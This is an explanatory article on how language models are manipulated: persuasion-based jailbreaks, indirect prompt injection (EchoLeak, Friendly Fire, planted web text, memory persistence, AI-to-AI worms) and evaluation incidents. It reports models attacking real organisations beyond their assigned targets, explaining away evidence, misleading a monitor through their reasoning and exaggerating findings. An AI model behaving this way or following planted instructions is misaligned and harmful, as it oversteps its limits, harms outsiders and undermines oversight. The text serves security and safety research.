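These companies had put their instructions into the same context as the users' messages. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes how, for each reply, Microsoft's software sent the model the user's message, the recent conversation, the top search results and the hidden instructions, which Microsoft called the "metaprompt". The model could print those instructions as easily as any other text in its context, and a user's later message could outweigh them.

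Goodside's translation request and the passage to be translated were one undivided piece of text. Later chat models did separate the developer's message from the user's, but this only helps if training has taught the model which to follow when the two conflict. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI found in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that language models often gave a developer's instructions the same priority as text from untrusted users and third parties. Training had taught the models to do what people asked, and the requests usually came from users.

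A model can't solve this by ignoring its users. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, a chatbot that sells cars should speak Spanish if a customer asks, because this helps the dealer sell cars, but it should refuse if the customer tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for a dollar. The model therefore has to judge whether each request fits the purpose that the developer gave it. Wallace and colleagues thought such a bot should also refuse to explain the Navier–Stokes equations, which White had asked the Chevrolet bot to solve.

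### How little the bots could do

These cases are good evidence that a stranger could change what a chatbot said. Anyone could reach the bots, which accepted much of what people told them but had very little power to act on it. Nothing in the reports suggests that the Chevrolet bot could sign a contract or release a car, and DPD's bot could not find a parcel. The Remoteli.io bot probably had the most power, because it let strangers publish statements from a company's account.

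Willison told Ars Technica in 2022 that the damage depended on who saw the output. If only the person using the tool saw it, the worst likely outcome was an embarrassing screenshot. Bakke's instructions affected only Bakke's own conversation, whereas Tay's users may have changed how it behaved towards everyone.

A chatbot's statements can still cost its operator money if the operator has to honour them. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for a bereavement refund later. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay. Moffatt sued and won, and the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions (University of Sydney, 2026). A court would probably treat Bakke's case differently, because he dictated the answer he wanted, whereas Moffatt asked an honest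 question and relied on the answer.

The famous cases are also poor evidence of how often such attacks worked, because people share amusing screenshots but not refusals. Of the companies involved, only Fullpath gave a count of the failures, and it had an obvious interest in making the number look good.

### The same overrides in 2026

Most current models follow the company when a user simply contradicts it. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) gave 32 model configurations a company's rule and then a user's request that conflicted with it. DPD or the Chevrolet dealer could have used some of these rules, such as bans on disparagement and on discussing competitors. On average, the models followed the company's rules 84.6% of the time.

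*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested how eight models responded when a user's request contradicted a company's harmless rule about formatting, wording or style. Some models favoured the company, some favoured the user, and for others it made no difference who gave the instruction. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, usually followed the user, but its internal activity indicated which side it would follow. Altering that activity raised its compliance with the company's rule from 13.2% to 53.0%, though the researchers tried this on only four conflicts.

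In one model family, Gemma 4, the larger models gave more weight to the company's instructions. A business that runs its chatbot on a small, cheap model may therefore still have much the same problem as Remoteli.io.

McCauley and colleagues also allowed the user only one message per test. Liu and Beauchamp both got what they wanted by trying again, so the average probably makes the models look more resistant than they would be against someone with a few hours to keep trying.

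## 2023 to 2026: experiments on whether language models can be persuaded

Colin Fraser got his discount by claiming to be a manager, and DPD's chatbot swore when Ashley Beauchamp asked it again. People use the same sorts of tactics on each other. Since 2023, researchers have tested how well flattery, argument and false authority work on language models.

The experiments measure different outcomes. A model might change a stated belief, for example by agreeing that the Earth is flat after denying it. It might grant a request it would normally refuse. Or it might act on a false account of its situation, such as by attacking a company after being told that the company has hired someone to test its defences. An adversary could gain much more from an office assistant that acts on a stranger's false story about who sent him than from a model that agrees the Earth is flat.

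### Arguing a model out of a fact

In an early study, *The Earth is Flat because...* (2024), Xu and colleagues tested whether persuasive conversation could change models' beliefs about misinformation. In such experiments, a model may agree with the user without changing the answer it would otherwise give. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) checks for this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, by asking the original question again without the persuasive arguments. A belief counts as changed only if the new answer is different.

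Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, chose five facts that most people would be very reluctant to give up: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They tried to talk eight models from October 2025, and then eight successor models from February 2026, out of believing these facts. They repeated each 20-turn conversation five times for each model and fact, and the user applied a different form of pressure at each turn. The user appealed to friendship, questioned whether a model can know anything, exploited earlier concessions and criticised the way the model argued, but never offered evidence against the fact itself.

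Every model was persuaded at least once. An appeal to friendship was sometimes enough with the October models, and some withdrew their support for evolution after agreeing that partners should share beliefs. GPT-4o accepted that the Earth was flat, then described how the horizon and the Sun would look from it.

Some of the February models rejected these appeals, even when the user threatened to end the conversation, but they were still vulnerable to scepticism. They typically conceded that their confidence only reflected their training, applied that concession to ordinary facts, and then gave up the fact in question.

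The test was demanding because Sokol and colleagues recorded a failure at a given turn if a model gave way in even one of the five conversations, and they counted withholding judgement as giving way. They also had no human comparison. A philosophy student might admit to being unable to prove that the Earth is round but believe it as firmly as before. Sokol and colleagues would expect a person to concede the argument and keep the belief, but no model did this when it gave way.

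The concession also lasts only as long as the conversation remains in the model's context, because talking to a model doesn't change its weights.

### Persuading a model to grant a request

When a model abandons a fact, it has usually been argued out of it, but it may grant a forbidden request just because it was given a more appealing version of that request.

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, marketing and other fields, including logical argument, expert endorsement, flattery and threats. They trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests using each technique, and sent 33,600 of the results to an ordinary GPT-3.5. The ordinary model blocked the 42 original requests but complied with many of the rewritten ones. Logical argument and appeals to authority were among the most effective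 techniques, and threats were generally less effective.

They then tried 50 other harmful requests on five models. If one technique failed, they started a new conversation and tried the next, going through the full list of 40 up to ten times. This worked for 92% of the requests on Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-4 and for 94% on GPT-3.5. The attacker had up to 400 attempts at each request, so these rates mostly measure the effect of repeated attempts rather than how often a single persuasive message works. With up to 120 attempts, the success rate was 88% on GPT-4 and zero on two early Claude models.

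The rewritten requests differed from the originals in more than persuasiveness. For example, they were longer and often gave a respectable reason for asking. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by comparing each persuasive message with a similar one that lacked the persuasion. The team included Robert Cialdini, a psychologist whose book *Influence* describes the seven principles they tested. To test authority, for instance, they told the model either that a famous AI developer had promised it would help or that a man with no knowledge of AI had promised this.

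Across 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, persuasive messages raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. Some of the requests were for instructions to make restricted drugs. The rest asked the model to insult the user, who often said that this was fine, and complying with those is at most a minor security breach.

In the follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked only for help with making regulated substances. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which can all work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each model was tested on six substances and seven persuasion principles, with two versions of each message and 500 conversations per combination, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

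| Principle | What the persuasive version adds | Insults, GPT-4o mini, 2025 | Regulated substances, three models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert backs or makes the request | 32% to 72% | 25% to 35% |
| Commitment | The model has just granted a milder request | 19% to 100% | 47% to 83% |
| Liking | The user praises the model | 28% to 50% | 19% to 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has gone to some trouble for the model | 12% to 23% | 24% to 31% |
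| Scarcity | Time is running out | 13% to 85% | 54% to 63% |
| Social proof | Others commonly do the same | 90% to 96% | 57% to 76% |
| Unity | The user claims a bond, such as family | 2% to 47% | 23% to 45% |

Each principle raised compliance in all three models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. This is strong evidence that the effect is real and not specific to one company's training.

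This experiment is weaker evidence about the most dangerous requests, because Meincke and colleagues used a pilot to choose substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with. Persuasion could therefore change a borderline decision, but the experiment did not test whether it would work on a request that a model refuses every time. The three models were also the smaller, cheaper ones in their makers' ranges.

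Commitment had the largest effect in 2026, but that effect is also the hardest to interpret. In Meincke and colleagues' example, the comparison message is the forbidden question alone, while in the persuasive version the model first answers a question about a related substance. That earlier answer may act as a commitment, but it also adds relevant chemistry to the context, and the model may just be continuing in the same way.

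Persuasion raised compliance by about 39 percentage points in the first study and 16 in the second. Meincke and colleagues think the newer models are more resistant, but note that the first study also included an easier request. Some of the newer models detected the persuasion, and one wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to "butter me up". These models had reasoning switched on throughout, so the experiment couldn't measure how much it helped.

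Repeating a request in a new conversation may be at least as useful to an attacker as persuasion. If every conversation had the average chance of success, asking twice without persuasion would work 58% of the time, compared with 51.3% for asking once with it. The real figure for asking twice would be lower, because the averages combine models and substances with very different rates.

### Why models yield

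One explanation is that developers train models on human approval. In a common version of this training, people compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score, r, so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with higher scores. If raters choose an agreeable answer over an accurate one 60% of the time, the agreeable answer's score will be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, and training will push the model towards it. A modest preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model.

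There is some evidence that language models can be persuaded. According to Sokol and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback tend to agree with a user's stated position whether or not it is true, probably because the raters preferred agreeable answers.

A rival explanation is that models only imitate patterns in text. People in books and online conversations often defer to experts, return favours and finish what they have started. A model that has learned to predict such text might comply with an expert's request because that is what people in the text usually do. It would not need training on approval, or to feel flattered or obliged.

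Meincke and colleagues consider it plausible that models yield to these pressures because they imitate human writing, or because training on human feedback rewards responses that people approve of. They can't tell which explanation is right because they tested only finished models. Tests at earlier stages could help, since models should yield before any training on human feedback if imitation is enough, and should yield more as that training goes on if approval is responsible.

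Zeng and colleagues failed to persuade early Claude models. Those models had presumably learned from much the same sort of human writing as GPT-4, so imitating human writing doesn't easily explain, on its own, why they resisted. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's use of feedback from an AI may have made the difference. But other kinds of jailbreak also succeeded no more than 4% of the time on those models, so they may have just been stricter about harmful requests.

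Training may also explain why some models resisted appeals to friendship in February 2026. OpenAI has reported training GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Sokol and colleagues caution that they could not establish what caused the improvement.

Some yielding is also sensible, because an expert's support is weak evidence that a request is legitimate. But this can't explain everything in the table. A 60-second deadline has no bearing on whether an insult is appropriate, yet it helped raise GPT-4o mini's compliance from 13% to 85%.

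### The spies who posed as security testers

A false account of the situation can make a harmful request look legitimate, so that a model has no reason to refuse it, whereas flattery and deadlines leave the request itself unchanged.

This is especially easy in computer security. Companies hire specialists to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and these specialists use many of the same commands as criminals. The specialists have the company's permission, but a model can't tell that from the commands.

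A Chinese state-sponsored group took advantage of this in 2025, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. The group's members claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. They also built software that kept track of the overall plan and split each intrusion into small jobs that looked innocent by themselves, such as checking whether a password worked.

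Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The group had tried to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had succeeded with a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the group had to check its results.

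The case is good evidence that a false story can help attackers get a model to do serious harm in the real world. Anthropic calls this "social engineering" of the model, a comparison OpenAI also makes for prompt injection. It is less clear how much the story contributed, because the group also split up the work, which hid most of the plan from Claude. This was a real operation, so nobody tested what would have happened if the group had split up the work but told the truth about it.

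The spies were Claude's users, and it attacked the organisations they chose, so they did not turn it against the people directing it. The equivalent of a hijacking would be persuading a Claude agent run by a target company to attack that company. Misuse of the kind Anthropic found has continued. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

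### Models told that they had no internet access

In 2026, testers mistakenly gave AI models a false account of their situation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had left off the safeguards that normally block hacking so that it could measure what the models could do.

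Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site where programmers download Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then recognised that the organisation was real and stopped.

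Anthropic first thought this was closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their conduct matches what their developers intend. The models had attacked real systems because the testers had told them nothing was real. In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic revised that view. It now thought the models had been too ready to explain away evidence and reckless in pursuing their tasks.

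The revision rests partly on experiments in which Anthropic edited the records of the incidents and reran the models from chosen points. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic showed this evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, they judged 79% of it more likely to have come from a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly made that judgment following only about 1 in 100 of its actions.

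Stronger hints changed what the model wrote more than what it did. Just before the model committed to the malicious package, they raised the share of responses acknowledging that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time either way. It abandoned the original route only when a line in its tool output explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

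Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but mistakenly assumed it was part of the exercise. Further proof that the company existed therefore made almost no difference, and the model still acted against it in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to 23%, most of which was harmless reading, and a direct note from the testers cut it to zero.

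The timing of a reminder also mattered. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within its assigned targets, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. An operator who states the rules only once, at the start of a long job, may be relying on them too much.

An adversary might exploit the same weakness by giving the model a false story early and letting it interpret everything else to fit. The incidents make this plausible but are not a test of it. No adversary took part. The false statement came from the testers, who were authorized to instruct the models and had also told them to hack something, and the models harmed outsiders while pursuing that task.

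This sort of behaviour can also occur without a false statement about internet access. In a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

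Mythos 5's reasoning about being in a simulation also misled another AI, a language model that Anthropic uses to monitor other models for sabotage and recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read this reasoning, but about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions.

Anthropic has since tested newer models in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they notice the test. In Anthropic's simulations, models that thought their surroundings were fake seemed more willing to do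 harm, though noticing a test could also make a model more careful.

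## 2023 to 2026: instructions hidden in what an AI agent reads

The spies who misled Claude had to talk to it, as did everyone who got a rude poem or a one-dollar car out of a company's chatbot. An operator has some control over such users because it can limit who uses the system and close abusers' accounts. That was no longer enough by early 2023, when chatbots had begun to read web pages and companies were building assistants that read email. An adversary could now put instructions in text that an AI would read, without ever using the system.

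Hidden instructions also changed who the victim was. When Chris Bakke talked the Chevrolet bot into a silly answer, the answer appeared on his own screen. Text planted on a web page affects a stranger who asks an innocent question, and the AI acts on the planted text with that stranger's permissions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) named this indirect prompt injection and gave the first systematic account of it.

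### The first demonstrations

The attacker that Greshake and colleagues describe cannot talk to the model or see the victim's conversation, but can write something the system is likely to read. The attacker can put text on a public page, perhaps using tricks to rank it high in search results, or send it by email. Researchers later used calendar invitations in the same way to operate devices in a home. An attacker can also add the text to something people copy from a website, so that they unknowingly paste it into a chatbot.

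Greshake and colleagues tested these ideas on Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, and on mock applications they built from OpenAI's models. The mock applications could search, handle email, look up contacts and save notes, but all the content was fake. For Bing Chat, the team used a browser feature that let the chatbot read whatever page the user had open, and planted the instructions in files on their own computers, where nobody outside the team could come across them.

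They sorted the possible harms into six groups and demonstrated each of them.

| Harm | What happened in one demonstration | System |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The chatbot coaxed a user into revealing a name, then offered a link that would pass it on | Bing Chat |
| Fraud | The chatbot told the user to follow a link to claim a gift card | Bing Chat |
| Malware | The chatbot presented a harmful link as an urgent browser update | Bing Chat |
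| Intrusion | The assistant collected new instructions from the attacker's server before answering | Mock application |
| Manipulated content | The chatbot denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize | Bing Chat |
| Loss of service | The chatbot did a long, pointless task in the background and often timed out | Bing Chat |

The attacker could leave the wording to the model. In the test about names, the planted text instructed Bing Chat to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but gave no method. A researcher playing a journalist asked about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, asked whether the journalist had plans, moved on to the journalist's job, and then asked whether the journalist wrote under a pen name or a real one.

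Microsoft's filters also covered only part of what the model read. Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed a known jailbreak, but it followed similar instructions on a web page.

These demonstrations show that the attacks were possible against a real product, but not how often they would have worked, because Greshake and colleagues measured no success rates and played the victims themselves. They did report that many of their planted texts worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. An attack on a tool that suggests code was much less reliable and lost most of its effect inside larger programs.

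### One attack, step by step

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to compare three paper suppliers and recommend one. The agent can search the web, open pages, read the company's purchasing files and send email. One supplier wants to know what the company currently pays, so it has added text to its product page that human visitors can't see, asking any AI that reads the page to send it this information.

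Whatever the agent reads is added to its context and can influence its next step. The attack then goes as follows.

1. **Retrieval.** The agent opens the supplier's page. The software passes on the text of the page rather than its appearance, so the hidden paragraph enters the context along with the prices.
2. **A changed plan.** Without the paragraph, the most likely next action would be to open another supplier's page. With it, the model may decide to look in the purchasing files first. That need not seem strange, since the company's current prices are relevant to the comparison.
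3. **The tool calls.** The software receives a correctly written request to open a file that the agent has permission to read, so it opens the file. The prices are now in the context, and a second request sends them to the supplier.
4. **Back to work.** The agent opens the remaining pages and gives the manager a sensible recommendation.

The agent has done both the user's task and the adversary's, so the manager may never notice. No one stole a password or exploited a faulty program, and the agent had permission for each action.

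The second tool call can be a request for a web page or an image instead of an email. The request sends the server the address, so anyone who can get data written into that address can collect it at the other end. An operator who removes an agent's ability to send email may therefore still leave other ways for data to get out.

The attack works only if the second step does, which is a matter of probability. The same paragraph might fail on nine agents and work on the tenth. The failures hardly matter to the supplier, which can leave the paragraph in place for months and gets another attempt whenever an agent visits.

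### EchoLeak

Greshake and colleagues could not test Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, because they had no access to it. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, later tested it and found that a single email could make Copilot leak confidential data. Aim Labs told Microsoft privately in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and the flaw became public on 11 June as EchoLeak.

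*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how an attack on Copilot worked. Before answering a question, Copilot searches the user's mail and files for relevant material and adds it to its context. An outsider's email could therefore enter the context alongside confidential documents. When an employee asked about something sensitive, instructions in the email led Copilot to put the confidential details in the web address of an image. The employee's software then automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker.

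People called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to click a link or open an attachment. The employee only had to use Copilot as usual.

Three of Microsoft's protections failed:

- A classifier checked incoming text for prompt injection. Aim Labs worded its email as a request to a human colleague, and the classifier let it through.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one of the ways of writing a link.
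- A browser rule allowed images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from other sites on request.

The link filter and the browser rule had ordinary gaps that programmers can find and close. The classifier's mistake is harder to correct because office workers routinely send each other requests for project files. The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, so an employee who read the answer would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

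SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the flaw had a critical severity score of 9.3 and that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in a real attack. Microsoft had an interest in saying so, but it was well placed to know because the leaked data had to pass through one of its own services.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone using prompt injection to take data from an AI system in commercial use. This claim seems too strong, because the only people known to have used EchoLeak were the researchers who reported it, and Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Willison blames what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile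 text and a way to send data out. Meta warns against much the same combination in its Agents Rule of Two.

### The code checkers that ran the attacker's program

Copilot could leak only what it could read. A coding agent can also run programs, so an attacker who misleads it may gain control of the computer it is working on.

Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of the AI industry, demonstrated this in a brief published on 8 July 2026. They called the attack "Friendly Fire", according to The Hacker News (2026). They targeted Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex when used to check other people's code for security problems, a task that both companies advertise.

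Milanov and Khlaaf took a copy of geopy, a free software library that looks up geographical locations, and added a harmful program disguised as part of the project's security checks. They also edited the project's documentation to recommend those checks. Then they gave the agent a one-sentence request to test the project's security. The agent read the documentation, inspected the program, decided it was safe and ran it. At that point an attacker could have run commands on the user's machine.

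This worked on Claude Code with three Claude models. Milanov and Khlaaf designed the disguise for Claude Code, but it also worked unchanged on Codex running GPT-5.5.

The documentation recommended a security check, as such documents often do, and the agent mistook it for a genuine one. When Milanov and Khlaaf asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the code contained any prompt injections, neither model detected them.

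A cruder attempt was less successful. In May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a software testing tool, was in the news for adding an instruction for AI agents to delete jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, although AI Now notes that other agents did not. The comparison suggests that models have become better at spotting blatant commands than at spotting lies.

Both agents were running in modes in which an AI classifier approves most commands and refers only the doubtful ones to a person. The two companies offer these modes as a safer alternative to running with no checks. A user who reviewed every command personally could have refused this one, but might well have agreed to run something described as a security check.

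The AI Now Institute advises organisations not to use agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure, and it recommends against any agent that reads untrusted material while able to run arbitrary code. The experiment supports only a narrower conclusion, that an agent shouldn't run a stranger's program on a computer that matters. Human security analysts shouldn't either, and they generally open suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the programs can do little damage. AI Now responds that sandboxes have flaws too, and cites two recent ones in Claude Code's sandbox. Those flaws are a reason for caution, but Milanov and Khlaaf did not try to break out of a sandbox in this attack.

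### What people have planted on the web

Researchers built EchoLeak and Friendly Fire, and neither is known to have harmed anyone. Three security teams looked for instructions that other people had planted on real websites, and published their results in 2026.

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. It first picked out pages with well-known phrases from prompt injections, then used its Gemini model to classify the text by purpose, and people reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection contain many examples of it.

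Many of the remaining texts were pranks, such as an instruction to change the AI's tone of voice. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context, some wanted AI systems to recommend their business, and some wanted to keep AI systems away. One site lured AI readers to a page that never finished loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and several sites with commands to delete the files on a user's computer. It thought the deletion command it examined was unlikely to succeed, and it saw little sign that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods researchers had published.

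Google also found that its malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not say how many pages this involved, so the absolute increase could be large or trivial.

The method was also much better at finding clumsy attacks than clever ones. A search for familiar phrases would probably miss text like the EchoLeak email or the altered geopy documentation, which their designers wrote to look routine. The archive also leaves out most social media and all private email. Google acknowledged that its findings might be incomplete.

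*Fooling AI Agents*, a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes twelve cases from the company's monitoring. One page contained instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Another was meant to make them buy running shoes, and a spa in Costa Rica wanted only positive reviews. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make the AI produce something irrelevant. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2%.

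Unit 42 rated each attempt by the harm its author apparently intended, so a hidden line telling an AI to delete its database counted as "critical" even if it had no chance of working. The figures therefore describe only what people wrote on their websites. More than a third of the attempts were in plain view on the page, which suggests little sophistication.

The most elaborate attempt was on a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount. Its author had hidden instructions telling AI ad reviewers to approve it, and Unit 42 found one page with 24 separate attempts. In its headline, Unit 42 called this the first real-world "bypass" of an AI ad reviewer, but it also wrote that it knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a working reviewer.

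### How much of it worked

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company found on live websites. In one, a page disguised as software documentation presented a $3 licence as something developers needed to fix an error, and contained hidden instructions for AI agents to buy the licence. In the other, a site impersonating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official site.

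Zscaler built its own agent, gave it a simulated payment tool with no spending limit, and ran it with 26 different language models. Four of them paid for the fake licence: two Llama models from Meta, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is about 15% of the models, but the share of attacks that succeed could differ because people use some models far more than others.

The fake DeBank site was less successful. No model accepted it when Zscaler also supplied the real site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it appeared among other web sources that didn't include the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given no other sources. This is encouraging for operators, because it is easy to give an agent a reliable reference.

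Zscaler wrote that these results demonstrated "measurable real-world impact", but the payments took place in a test environment. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler thought the money might date from earlier schemes. The site also tried to cheat human developers, so even a payment of the requested amount could have come from a person. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the attackers may have kept the price low to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts.

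Later accounts can misreport attempts as losses. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, states that the two campaigns resulted in financial losses, but Zscaler had not reported any. The three teams' findings also can't simply be added together, because the site selling running shoes appears in both Unit 42's list and Zscaler's.

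None of the three teams documented a real user who lost money or data. This may be partly because most of the planted text was crude, and few people had yet given an agent both a payment method and the freedom to use it. But successful attacks are also the hardest to observe. A victim whose agent finished its work as usual might not know that anything had happened, and a company that did find out might prefer not to announce it. An attack on one particular company would also be hard to find by searching the public web, because it would more likely arrive by email.

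These reports suggest only that many people have tried this kind of attack, mostly without much skill, and that their known gains are close to nothing. Google expects attempts to become more frequent and more sophisticated, since agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to do their work more cheaply. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for these attacks by August 2026.

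### Attacks that persist or spread

The attack in the paper supplier example ends when the agent finishes its task and clears its context. It can last longer if the agent keeps notes.

Greshake and colleagues showed that an attack can persist after an AI assistant is reset. They used a mock GPT-4 assistant that could save information between conversations. Planted text made the assistant store part of the attack in its memory. After the reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes on the last conversation. It then read the stored text and followed it again. The text only made the assistant talk like a pirate, but it could have contained something worse.

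Unlike data poisoning, this attack leaves the model unchanged, so deleting the note removes the problem. However, the operator has to find the note first, and by then the web page that caused it may have disappeared. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four attacks on agents that researchers published within about ten days in July.

Influence can also persist within one conversation. In their experiments with a seller's text that steered a shopping assistant, Wang and colleagues also ran longer conversations in which the simulated user raised objections. The seller's text stayed fixed, but the assistant adapted its arguments to each objection and kept promoting the seller's goal. Sometimes the text still shaped the conversation even when the user ended up refusing.

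An attack can spread if the agent can send messages. Greshake and colleagues built a mock email assistant that read a message containing planted text, looked in the user's address book and sent the text to the contacts there. If those contacts had similar assistants, the text could spread again in the same way, like a computer worm written in ordinary language.

Whether such a worm would take off depends on some simple arithmetic. Suppose each affected assistant writes to n people, a fraction a of them have an assistant that can read and send mail, and each of those assistants follows the planted text with probability p. The average number of new assistants affected by each one is

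R = n × a × p

If a user has 50 contacts, 20% of them have such an assistant, and the chance of success is 5%, then R is 0.5 and the worm dies out. If the chance of success is 20%, R is 2 and the number of newly affected assistants doubles each round until the worm runs out of new assistants to affect. A success rate that seems tolerable for one assistant could therefore cause an epidemic among many.

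Attacks on different companies are also unlikely to succeed or fail independently. Many companies use assistants based on the same few models, so a text that works on one assistant will probably work on others, as with Scharre's identical weapons. But a provider can fix its assistant for every customer at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak.

Agents that work together can pass on planted text without sending any email. One might summarise a hostile web page and save the summary where another agent will read it. The second agent then receives the attacker's claim from an agent it works with, with nothing to show that it came from a stranger. Greshake and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023 but did not test it. Their email demonstration used a single mock assistant and prepared messages, so it showed that one step of the spread could happen but did not establish the values of a and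 p.

### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, six government agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. The six included the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which announced the guidance in a notice (CISA, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the 30-page document as the first from the five countries' agencies devoted to AI agents.

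The guidance covers both attacks on agents and agents that misbehave on their own. According to NCSC-NZ, New Zealand's cyber security agency, it also covers risks from an agent's components and from the other systems connected to it. This scope seems right, since EchoLeak relied on a Teams service and Friendly Fire on a borrowed software library.

Its main advice is to limit what an agent can do. According to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Until security practices and standards mature, organisations should assume that an agent may behave unexpectedly, and should favour "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", according to a passage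 quoted in Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*.

An operator can follow this advice without knowing how often its model follows planted instructions. If an agent can reach only unimportant files, and someone can undo whatever it does, a successful attack does little harm. AI Now would keep agents out of critical infrastructure altogether. The agencies are less strict, but they agree that operators should not rely on the model to detect an attack.

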